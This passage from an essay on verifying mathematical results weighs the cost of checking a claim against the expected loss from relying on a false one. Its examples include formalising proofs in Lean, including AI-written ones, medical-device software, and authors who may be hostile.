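Panigrahy and Sharan point out that they constructed worst cases and do not claim that people reason better than AI systems in general. Ordinary problems rarely refer to the system trying to solve them.

### Matching the check to the stakes

Most of these losses come from treating every unverified claim the same way. A reader could instead act on some unverified claims and insist on a check for those where a mistake would do serious harm. Let q be the probability that a result is false, L the loss from relying on it if it is, and c the burden of checking it, including the delay. If the check would reveal any mistake, it is worth doing when q × L is greater than c.

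Suppose a mathematician wants to spend 500 hours building on a new lemma that has a 4 per cent chance of being false. If a false lemma would waste all that work, the expected loss is 20 hours. Formalising a ten-page proof by hand at 40 hours a page would take 400 hours, so it makes sense to go ahead without a check. If an AI system can formalise the proof overnight, and the mathematician needs only an hour to read the formal statement, the check is worthwhile. As formalisation takes less time, the flexible policy calls for more checks and becomes more like the strict one. For software that controls a medical device, an error would do so much harm that a check may be worth thousands of hours even when an error is very unlikely.

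People can also use an unverified result if they keep track of where they use it. Logical Intelligence proved that the Erdős counterexample followed from the deep theorem, which it left as an assumption. When Alexeev's version supplied the missing proof, nobody had to reconsider what the first version had shown. In September 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released three results on fluid equations that Lean had verified. According to Computational Complexity, he held back a fourth from publication because its verification hadn't finished.

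Buzzard applied the strict policy to one kind of source, AI-written mathematics. When a colleague sent him a 12-page AI-written answer to the Grothendieck question, he refused to read it and asked for a Lean version. The Lean version arrived four hours later, and he needed less than five minutes to confirm that it stated the right theorem and that Lean accepted the proof.

The formula is least useful when the author may be hostile. The reader has to estimate q, and a clever author can make a false result look as plausible as a true one. Such an author can also submit false results only where acting on them would do the most harm. The reader loses little by ignoring this author's unverified claims, because their plausibility is hardly any evidence that they are true.
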